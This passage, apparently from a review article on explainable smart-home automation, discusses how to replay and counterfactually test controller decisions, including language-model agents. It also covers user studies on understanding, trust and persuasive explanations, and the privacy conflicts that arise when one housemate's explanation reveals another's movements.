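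The data a home must store to replay a decision depends on its controller. For automation rules, it must store the text of the rules, the device states and any running timers. For a predictive controller, it must also store the forecast, the model of the house, the weights and limits, and the settings of the program that solved the problem. For a learned controller, it must store the network as it was when the decision was made. The learned controller in Indiana updated its parameters every midnight, so replaying Monday's decision on Tuesday would test a different controller unless someone had saved Monday's parameters.

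Decisions made by language models are the hardest to replay. The home needs the full prompt, the result of every tool call and the exact version of the model. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) conveniently presents the prompt, the tool log, a sample of the retrieved data, the decision and a short rationale side by side. But a model that runs on a company's servers can change without notice. Jonah and colleagues repeated each test three times, even with the setting meant to remove randomness, because the provider's servers could still return different outputs.

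A model that runs at home avoids some of these problems. Shioda and colleagues could save the complete reasoning text of gpt-oss-20b, which ran on their own equipment, but the GPT-5 service returned only a summary.

### Removing a cause and running again

Replay shows whether the record is sufficient, but not which parts of it mattered. To find out, someone can remove one rule or change one input and run the controller again, changing nothing else. Naagarajan and colleagues do this for predictive control by relaxing a limit and solving the problem again.

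These are the results for the two possible weights in the worked example.

| Change | Setpoint at €0.10 | Setpoint at €0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Remove the grid limit | 20 °C | 21 °C |
| Make electricity free | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Do both | 21 °C | 21 °C |

At €0.25, removing the limit raises the temperature, so the explanation "the grid limit kept the house below 21 °C" is faithful. At €0.10, removing the limit changes nothing, so the same explanation would mislead a resident who took it to mean the house would have been warmer without the limit.

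The €0.10 column also shows why overlapping causes need testing together. Making electricity free does not change the setpoint either, because the grid limit still rules out 21 °C, but making it free and removing the limit does. A faithful answer would be that heating to 21 °C cost more than the value the controller assigned to it, and that the grid limit would have ruled it out anyway.

Each additional possible cause doubles the number of combinations, so ten rules give 1,023 groups to remove. *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) describes software that avoids trying them all. It starts from what the user expected and checks whether the system could have done it under the conditions that applied. If not, it finds a set of conflicting conditions, removes one and checks again until the expected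 behaviour becomes possible. The removed conditions form the explanation.

If a housemate's cap and the grid limit both excluded 21 °C, the software would remove the cap, find that 21 °C was still impossible, then remove the grid limit and correctly name both.

The method does less well when removing either of two conditions would be enough to change the outcome. If a 5 kW limit covers the whole house and the car is charging at 3.7 kW, the heat pump has 1.3 kW left. Pausing the car or lifting the limit would both allow more heating. The software would pick one using weights somebody assigned to the conditions, and the resident would not learn about the other. The method also takes time, just over a minute for the largest example, a wind turbine with 31 internal states.

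A tester who removes an input such as the price has to choose a replacement, because the controller cannot run without a price. A replacement of €0.35 may leave the decision unchanged where €0.80 would change it. A learned controller may also behave strangely if the replacement creates a situation that was not in its training data, such as strong sunshine at midnight.

The test can also miss effects from earlier in the day. In the Tucson office, the controller cooled the room ahead of a low limit, then returned the setpoint to 26 °C when the limit took effect. Lifting the limit at that point would presumably leave the setpoint at 26 °C, so the limit would appear not to matter, even though the room was cooler than 26 °C because of the limit. The rerun has to begin before the precooling to catch this effect.

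A tester can check a language model's explanation by removing or changing the reason it gives. *Position* (2026) describes a test that builds a new prompt from the factors listed as decisive in a model's explanation, then checks whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. Suppose a home agent's explanation for charging the car at 1 a.m. is that electricity is cheapest then. The tester can change the prices so that 4 a.m. is cheapest. If the car still starts charging at 1 a.m., the price was probably not the reason.

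Another approach edits the reasoning text but not the question. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step with a contradictory one and has the agent continue from there. Because the agent rewrites all the later steps, they may differ partly by chance, so one changed answer proves little. The tester has to compare several edited runs with several unedited ones.

### Planting a cause

Replay and removal test a past decision, while planting a cause tests the explanation layer itself, because the tester knows the right answer in advance. The multiple-choice studies planted hints, and the ProvThings evaluation used 26 attacks written to test whether the system's graphs would recover them.

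The worked example allows a simple version of this test. A tester can run a copy of the controller with the weight at €0.10, ask why the house is at 20 °C, then change the weight to €0.25 and ask again. The setpoint and sensor readings stay the same, but the grid limit is now the deciding factor. If the explanation layer gives the same answer both times, its answers do not reflect the computation.

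This test requires a copy of the controller, its decisions with and without the planted cause, and the full text of each explanation. It should run in a simulator, since a false reading in a real home could unlock a door or switch off the heating. The test covers only the causes that someone thought to plant, and a conspicuous planted cause may be easier to detect than a real one. If the explanations are free text, somebody must decide what counts as mentioning the cause. In Young's study, that choice made a difference of 13 percentage points.

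### What a trace can establish for each controller

The table assumes that the home stores a trace of every decision along with the version of the controller that made it.

| Controller | What the trace establishes | What it leaves open | Test that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rules or a small decision tree | Which rule or branch ran, and on which readings | Whether another rule would have done the same | Replay without the rule, then without any overlapping rules as well |
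| Predictive controller | The forecast, limits, weights and chosen plan | Which limit, price or preference changed the choice | Solve again without each suspected cause, alone and in combination, starting before any preheating or precooling |
| Learned neural network | The inputs and the action | Which inputs mattered, and whether the rejected actions were really worse | Replay the saved network with changed inputs, and run the rejected actions in a simulator |
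| Language model that makes the decision | The prompt, the tool calls, the commands and the reasons it wrote | Whether those reasons influenced the commands | Change the stated reason and run the model several times, and plant causes in a simulated home |
| Any controller with a language model that describes it | The decision and the facts that the language model received | Whether the cause it names is the one that produced the decision | Remove the named cause from the controller, not from the text, and run the controller again |

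## Whether explanations help the people in the home

An explanation can match the system's computation exactly and still be useless to the person who asked for it. It may be too long to read, or it may not tell a resident who is cold what they could change. Researchers who test explanations on people have measured whether they can describe how the system works, feel they understand it, feel in control, and go along with its decisions. An explanation can improve one of these without improving another.

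### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

In an early test reported in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009), more than 200 people saw examples of how a sensor-driven system behaved, with different kinds of automatically generated explanation, and then answered questions about the system. Explanations of why the system had done something led to better understanding and more trust, while explanations of why it had not done something else led to poorer understanding, although people still performed adequately.

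This result is a reason to doubt that every answer should be contrastive. It arises possibly because a "why not" answer can leave out more. Suppose the heating comes on if the bedroom is below 18 °C and someone is home. Explaining why it came on requires mentioning both conditions, but explaining why it stayed off requires only the one that failed, so the resident may never learn about the other. Knowing only the failed condition is enough to fix the immediate problem but not to predict when the heating will come on.

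In *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior*, Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues (2018) tested explanations for a hybrid heat pump, which can switch between electricity and gas. Sixty people went through five simulated situations, such as the system preheating the house or delaying the heating to help the grid. Equal groups of 15 saw no explanation, text, a graph, or both text and a graph. A typical text said when the house would reach 19 °C and listed what the system had taken into account, such as the indoor and outdoor temperatures, how well the home holds its heat, and the resident's comfort and savings settings.

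The explanations, especially the text, helped people describe the system more accurately. They did not significantly change how well people felt they understood it, and no version changed how much people trusted it. The more people felt they understood the system, the more they trusted it (a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect), but their actual understanding was not linked to trust. A company that judges its explanations by customers' trust in the system could therefore choose the one that feels clearest over the one that teaches people most.

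Explanations may also make people feel less in control. *The Effect of Explanation Design on User Perception* (2023) describes ten interviews and an online experiment with 452 people about Philips Hue, a brand of smart lights. Participants liked the idea of explanations, but receiving one could reduce their sense of control over the lighting. Perhaps a message explaining why the lights dimmed reminds people that they did not dim them. If so, it would help to let people change the decision in the same place they read the reason for it, as Stumpf and colleagues did with a button for editing the heating schedule. They did not test whether the button made people feel more in control, because a laboratory cannot easily simulate a room warming up.

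### How much detail, and for whom

People in a one-hour experiment are using the system for the first time. *Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability* (Jakobi et al., 2018) equipped 12 households with do-it-yourself smart-home systems and followed them for two years. At first, participants looked for detailed information on a web dashboard. Later they switched to phones and displays in the room, and paid attention to the system only when something was going wrong.

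Twelve households is a small sample, but the change suggests that short experiments overstate how much detail people will want in their second year. It also makes the stored record more important, because a resident who checks the dashboard daily may catch a fault as it happens, but one who looks only after three cold nights needs the traces from all three.

Jakobi and colleagues conclude that a system's explanations should be socially meaningful rather than technically complete, for instance by relating what it did to the household's routines. Nilsson, in focus groups with 32 potential users, likewise found that people expect an autonomous home to be accountable socially as well as computationally. Most families would probably prefer a social answer, such as "The heating came on because someone got home from school", to a technical one, such as "The hallway sensor detected movement at 16:41".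 But the social answer involves an extra guess, because the sensor cannot tell who or what moved.

Detailed explanations help when a risk is hard to see. *From psychological traits to safety warnings* (2023) reports a small pilot in which people looked through ready-made automation rules and decided whether to use them. Some saw only a short label warning of a privacy or security risk, while others saw a detailed explanation of it. Everyone who got the detailed version found it useful, compared with 75 per cent of those who got labels. They also changed their minds more often, especially about rules whose risk was not obvious, while people who saw only labels very rarely did.

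The person who most needs an explanation may not be the person the decision is for. According to *Designing for Healthy, Affordable, and Sustainable Human-HVAC Interactions for Heating* (2026), a summary of doctoral research, people who are vulnerable to the cold already know their own needs well, but the people they live with may not. The advice should therefore go mostly to the rest of the household. For example, the system should explain why a grandmother's room is at 22 °C to the grandson who keeps turning it down to save money, rather than to her.

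These differences make it hard to set one level of detail for a household. A reasonable default would be a one-sentence explanation, with the readings and rules one tap away. Stumpf and colleagues reached a similar design, with text first and a graph on request. Preferences for the form of the sentence also vary. In a study of 17 people by Trapp and colleagues, about half had no clear favourite.

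### Attribution charts in the home

Software can easily produce a chart that scores every input, using Shapley values or a similar method. In *Explaining AI Decisions*, Shajalal, Boden and colleagues (2024) made such charts for two household tasks and considered whether residents could use them.

The first task was to forecast a home's energy use for the coming week from past readings of its appliances. A chart showed how much each appliance contributed to the forecast on each day. Because this was hard to read, the researchers added up the contributions and drew a simpler bar chart, in which cooking contributed the most. A family has to cook even if it knows that cooking uses the most electricity, and the researchers concluded that even the simpler chart would not help people use less energy.

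A more basic problem was the accuracy of the forecasts. For the four homes reported, the average percentage error ranged from 0.41 to 0.82, which would normally mean 41 to 82 per cent. A chart can accurately divide such a forecast among the appliances without showing residents that the total may be far off.

The second task was to predict whether a person would want a room warmer, cooler or unchanged, using data from 14 people. The best model was right about 85 per cent of the time. Its most important inputs overall were the person's sensitivity to temperature, experience of cold, age, weight and working hours. For one prediction, the most important were sensitivity, height and the temperature at the ankle. A developer might learn from these lists that the model relies on odd inputs. A resident cannot change their height, and would have to infer from the ankle temperature that putting on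 socks might help.

Shajalal and colleagues judged their charts themselves and did not show them to any residents. They cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training could not understand Shapley charts well enough, but it covered education and finance. They also cite research in which households preferred amounts of money to kilowatt-hours. The closest evidence from heating comes from Stumpf and colleagues, whose participants often found complex graphs overwhelming and confusing, although some loved them.

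A lack of suitable systems may be one reason so few people have tested such charts at home. McAreavey, Bauters and Liu observe in *A Smart Home Testbed for Evaluating XAI with Non-experts* that research on explanations has favoured developers over home users, partly because home users need a complete working product before there is anything to explain. Their testbed provides two such products, a battery scheduler and a radiator valve, and researchers can simulate the battery instead of buying one for every home. The paper describes the software but has no results from residents.

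### Persuading without informing

Stumpf and colleagues said openly that they wanted people to leave the heating alone. Before the experiment with 60 people, they took 14 participants through five imagined situations using a paper mock-up of the controls. Participants wanted to step in when they were uncomfortable or when the system did something unexpected, but a suitable explanation could dissuade them. An unsuitable explanation could make them abandon the system or distrust their energy company.

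This aim is defensible. A heat pump may start at four in the morning because electricity is cheap and the house warms up slowly. A resident who switches it off may end up with a colder house when they get up and a higher bill. But two network companies funded the project, which studied how homes could shift their electricity demand. A message that keeps residents from interfering is useful to a network whether or not the residents benefit. The participants also saw only paper materials, so the study did not test how they would respond when they were actually cold.

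*The Emergence of Explainability of Intelligent Systems*, by Sardianos, Varlamis and colleagues (2020), is often cited for the claim that explanations make people save energy. Its summary reports a 19 per cent increase in accepted recommendations. The study's eight participants, all office workers, went through the same simulated week three times. They received phone messages suggesting that they turn off the lights or air conditioning in a simulated office.

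| Message | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| The time and the suggested action | 51% |
| The same, plus a fact about money or emissions | 55% |
| The same, plus the conditions in the office and the reason | 70% |

The increase from 51 to 70 per cent is 19 percentage points, or about 37 per cent in relative terms. Fifteen of those points came with the reasons. The facts about money and emissions, which the summary credits for the increase, added only 4 points, and the results varied so much between people that the researchers treat the first two versions as comparable.

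Even that increase may be weak evidence about real offices. Unlike the plain message, the full message included whether participants were supposed to be in the room and whether it was cool enough outside to open a window. People in a real office would already know these things, so part of the apparent effect of the explanation may come from giving participants these basic facts. The paper also always describes the three versions in the same order, and if participants saw them in that order, practice could have helped too.

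Another result looks more like pure persuasion. People accepted 68 per cent of the suggestions when the fact about savings gave the actual amount so far, 74 per cent when it gave a monthly amount and 75 per cent when it gave a yearly one. These figures deserve some caution because they are hard to reconcile with the 55 and 70 per cent above, which cover the same messages. A yearly figure can help people see what a habit costs, but it also makes the habit look far more expensive without adding any information about whether to turn off the air conditioning now.

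Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, tested the effect of explanations that have nothing to do with the decision. They asked 162 people to judge whether someone was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day or whether water was safe to drink. After each answer, participants saw a prediction from a system called SAL3 and could change their answer. SAL3 chose at random, and the researchers picked cases in which it was right exactly half the time.

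One group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw explanations, such as that 86 per cent of people with similar values for age, blood sugar and smoking were also at low risk. The figures came from real data, but SAL3 had not used them. The explanations left out how many similar people there were.

When SAL3 disagreed with them, people who saw an explanation had 2.2 times the odds of switching to its answer. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 4.56, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Among participants who had no confidence in their first answer, explanations raised the estimated share who switched from about 71 to 87 per cent. People who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers and had 2.7 times the odds of reporting greater trust in the system.

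The experiment had no group with faithful explanations, so it cannot show whether false reasons persuade people as well as true ones. It also did not involve home automation. Still, homes contain both kinds of decision that Sadeghi and colleagues distinguish, those that people can easily check and those that they cannot. Anyone can see that the door is unlocked, but hardly anyone can tell whether heating at 4 a.m. was cheaper than heating at 6, so a plausible explanation of the heating schedule can more easily mislead them.

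### What fewer overrides mean

Companies can easily count how often residents override a thermostat, but the count alone may be a poor measure of success. Programmes that reduce demand at busy times have a high rate of overrides, according to *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025). A resident may override a change because it comes at a bad time, because it looks expensive or because they want to decide for themselves. An explanation might address the first two reasons, but residents who want to decide for themselves may already understand the system perfectly.

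An override can even be a form of cooperation. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) examined smart-thermostat data from a severe cold spell in which Michigan households received an emergency request to save energy. The share of thermostats on "hold", which overrides the normal schedule, rose from 27 to 40 per cent in Michigan and from 28 to 38 per cent in comparison states without the request, so most of Michigan's increase was probably a response to the cold. Some overrides may have turned the heating up and others down, and a simple count does not separate the two.

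An invented example shows how a count can make the wrong explanation look better. Over 100 evenings, a controller makes a good choice on 80 and a bad one on the other 20, when it treats an occupied house as empty. Three groups of residents get different messages.

| Message | Overrides on 80 good evenings | Overrides on 20 bad evenings | All overrides | Evenings that go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
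| None | 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| "Your home is saving energy for you" | 8 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| "Set to 17 °C because nobody seems to be home" | 4 | 16 | 20 | 8 |

An evening is bad if the resident overrides a good choice or accepts a bad one. The reassuring message produces the fewest overrides, but three times as many bad evenings as the informative one. The reassuring message would therefore look best in a trial that reported only the total number of overrides.

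To tell whether residents understand the system or just comply with it, researchers need to know which decisions were wrong for them. Sukkerd and colleagues knew this in their robot experiment because they included routes that did not suit the participant's priorities. In a home, researchers could ask residents about a decision when they override it, or have them predict what the system will do in a new situation. If residents override less but predict no better, the explanations have probably only calmed them.

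There is little field evidence on whether explanations help the people in a home. In *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) reviewed 541 studies from several disciplines and found that the disciplines' forms of evidence are only partly connected. For example, an engineer may have the log of an override and a sociologist may have a resident's reasons for one, but a researcher needs both, plus the explanation the resident saw, to tell whether the resident understood the system or only complied with it. Field trials of explanations from 2025 and 2026 seem to be very rare, if any exist. Claims that explanations reduce household energy use therefore rest mostly on simulations and on what people say they would do.

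### When one resident's answer reveals another's secret

Most of these experiments treat the user as one person, but a home's data usually describe several people. Suppose Lena and Omar share a flat and split the bills. The heating drops to 17 °C when both are out. Omar has lost his job but has not told Lena. On Wednesday evening, she sees that the heating ran from ten in the morning and asks why.

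The full answer is that Omar's phone joined the Wi-Fi at 10:02, and that his rule heats the flat to 20 °C when he is home. This answer is faithful and easy to understand, but it also reveals to Lena where Omar was, when he arrived and what rule he had set. She has a fair claim to know why she is paying for daytime heating, as Omar does to tell her the news himself.

| Remedy | What Lena reads | What it hides | What goes wrong |
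|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the name | "A resident came home at 10:02" | Who it was | With two residents, she knows it was Omar |
| Blur the time | "Someone was home during the day" | When he arrived | She still learns he was home, and a sensor fault is harder to spot |
| Give only the rule | "The flat heats to 20 °C when someone is home" | The phone data | The rule ran, so she can infer the rest |
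| Give only totals | "Daytime heating cost €6 this week" | Which days he was home | She cannot find out why it ran on Wednesday |
| Refuse | "This reason involves another resident" | The time and the rule | The refusal points to Omar |
| Ask Omar first | Nothing until he agrees | Everything, if he says no | A "no" looks suspicious |

Removing names from explanations protects privacy better in a house of six than in a flat for two, where Lena can tell that the other person is Omar. Refusing to explain the heating to her hides whether Omar was home only if the software also refuses when he was out. It could, for example, give no reasons for any heating that took place while she was away. But then she could not discover that a faulty sensor had kept the heating on in an empty flat all month.

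A counterfactual answer has the same problem, because "it would have stayed at 17 °C if nobody had been home" reveals just as surely that Omar was there. Checking each answer separately is not enough either, because Lena could ask about the heating every day and piece together his timetable from replies that each reveal very little. If she can open the temperature graph, she may not need to ask at all, so any limit on explanations has to cover the temperature history as well.

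The software could also give a harmless but false reason, such as that it was cold outside. This would protect Omar by misleading Lena, and once residents found out that the software does this, they would have no reason to believe its other answers. It is better for the software to leave out information and say that it has done so than to give a false reason.

Deciding by role who may see what, as SmartEx does, can reinforce unequal power in a household. *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022) cites research showing that smart homes reproduce existing power relations, and that the person who runs the system gets more functions while others depend on that person's knowledge and control. *The irony of the smart home*, based on five visits to each of 30 households over 15 months, also found that power relations and house rules shape how people use the devices. If one partner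 is controlling the other, the administrator may be the person who should not get the full explanation.

*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) recommends separate permissions for each household member, and interfaces that show what the system collects and who can see it. For explanations, this could mean that Omar decides who sees reasons based on his phone's location, regardless of who owns the flat. The system could also show him who has asked about him, although that would reveal Lena's curiosity. No study seems to have tested how much residents learn about one another from a home's explanations, or which of these limits they would accept.

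The system can answer part of Lena's question without any information about Omar. She wants to know what the daytime heating costs and whether she can limit it. The system can tell her it costs €6 and let her propose a daytime maximum, which Omar would then have to accept or discuss with her.
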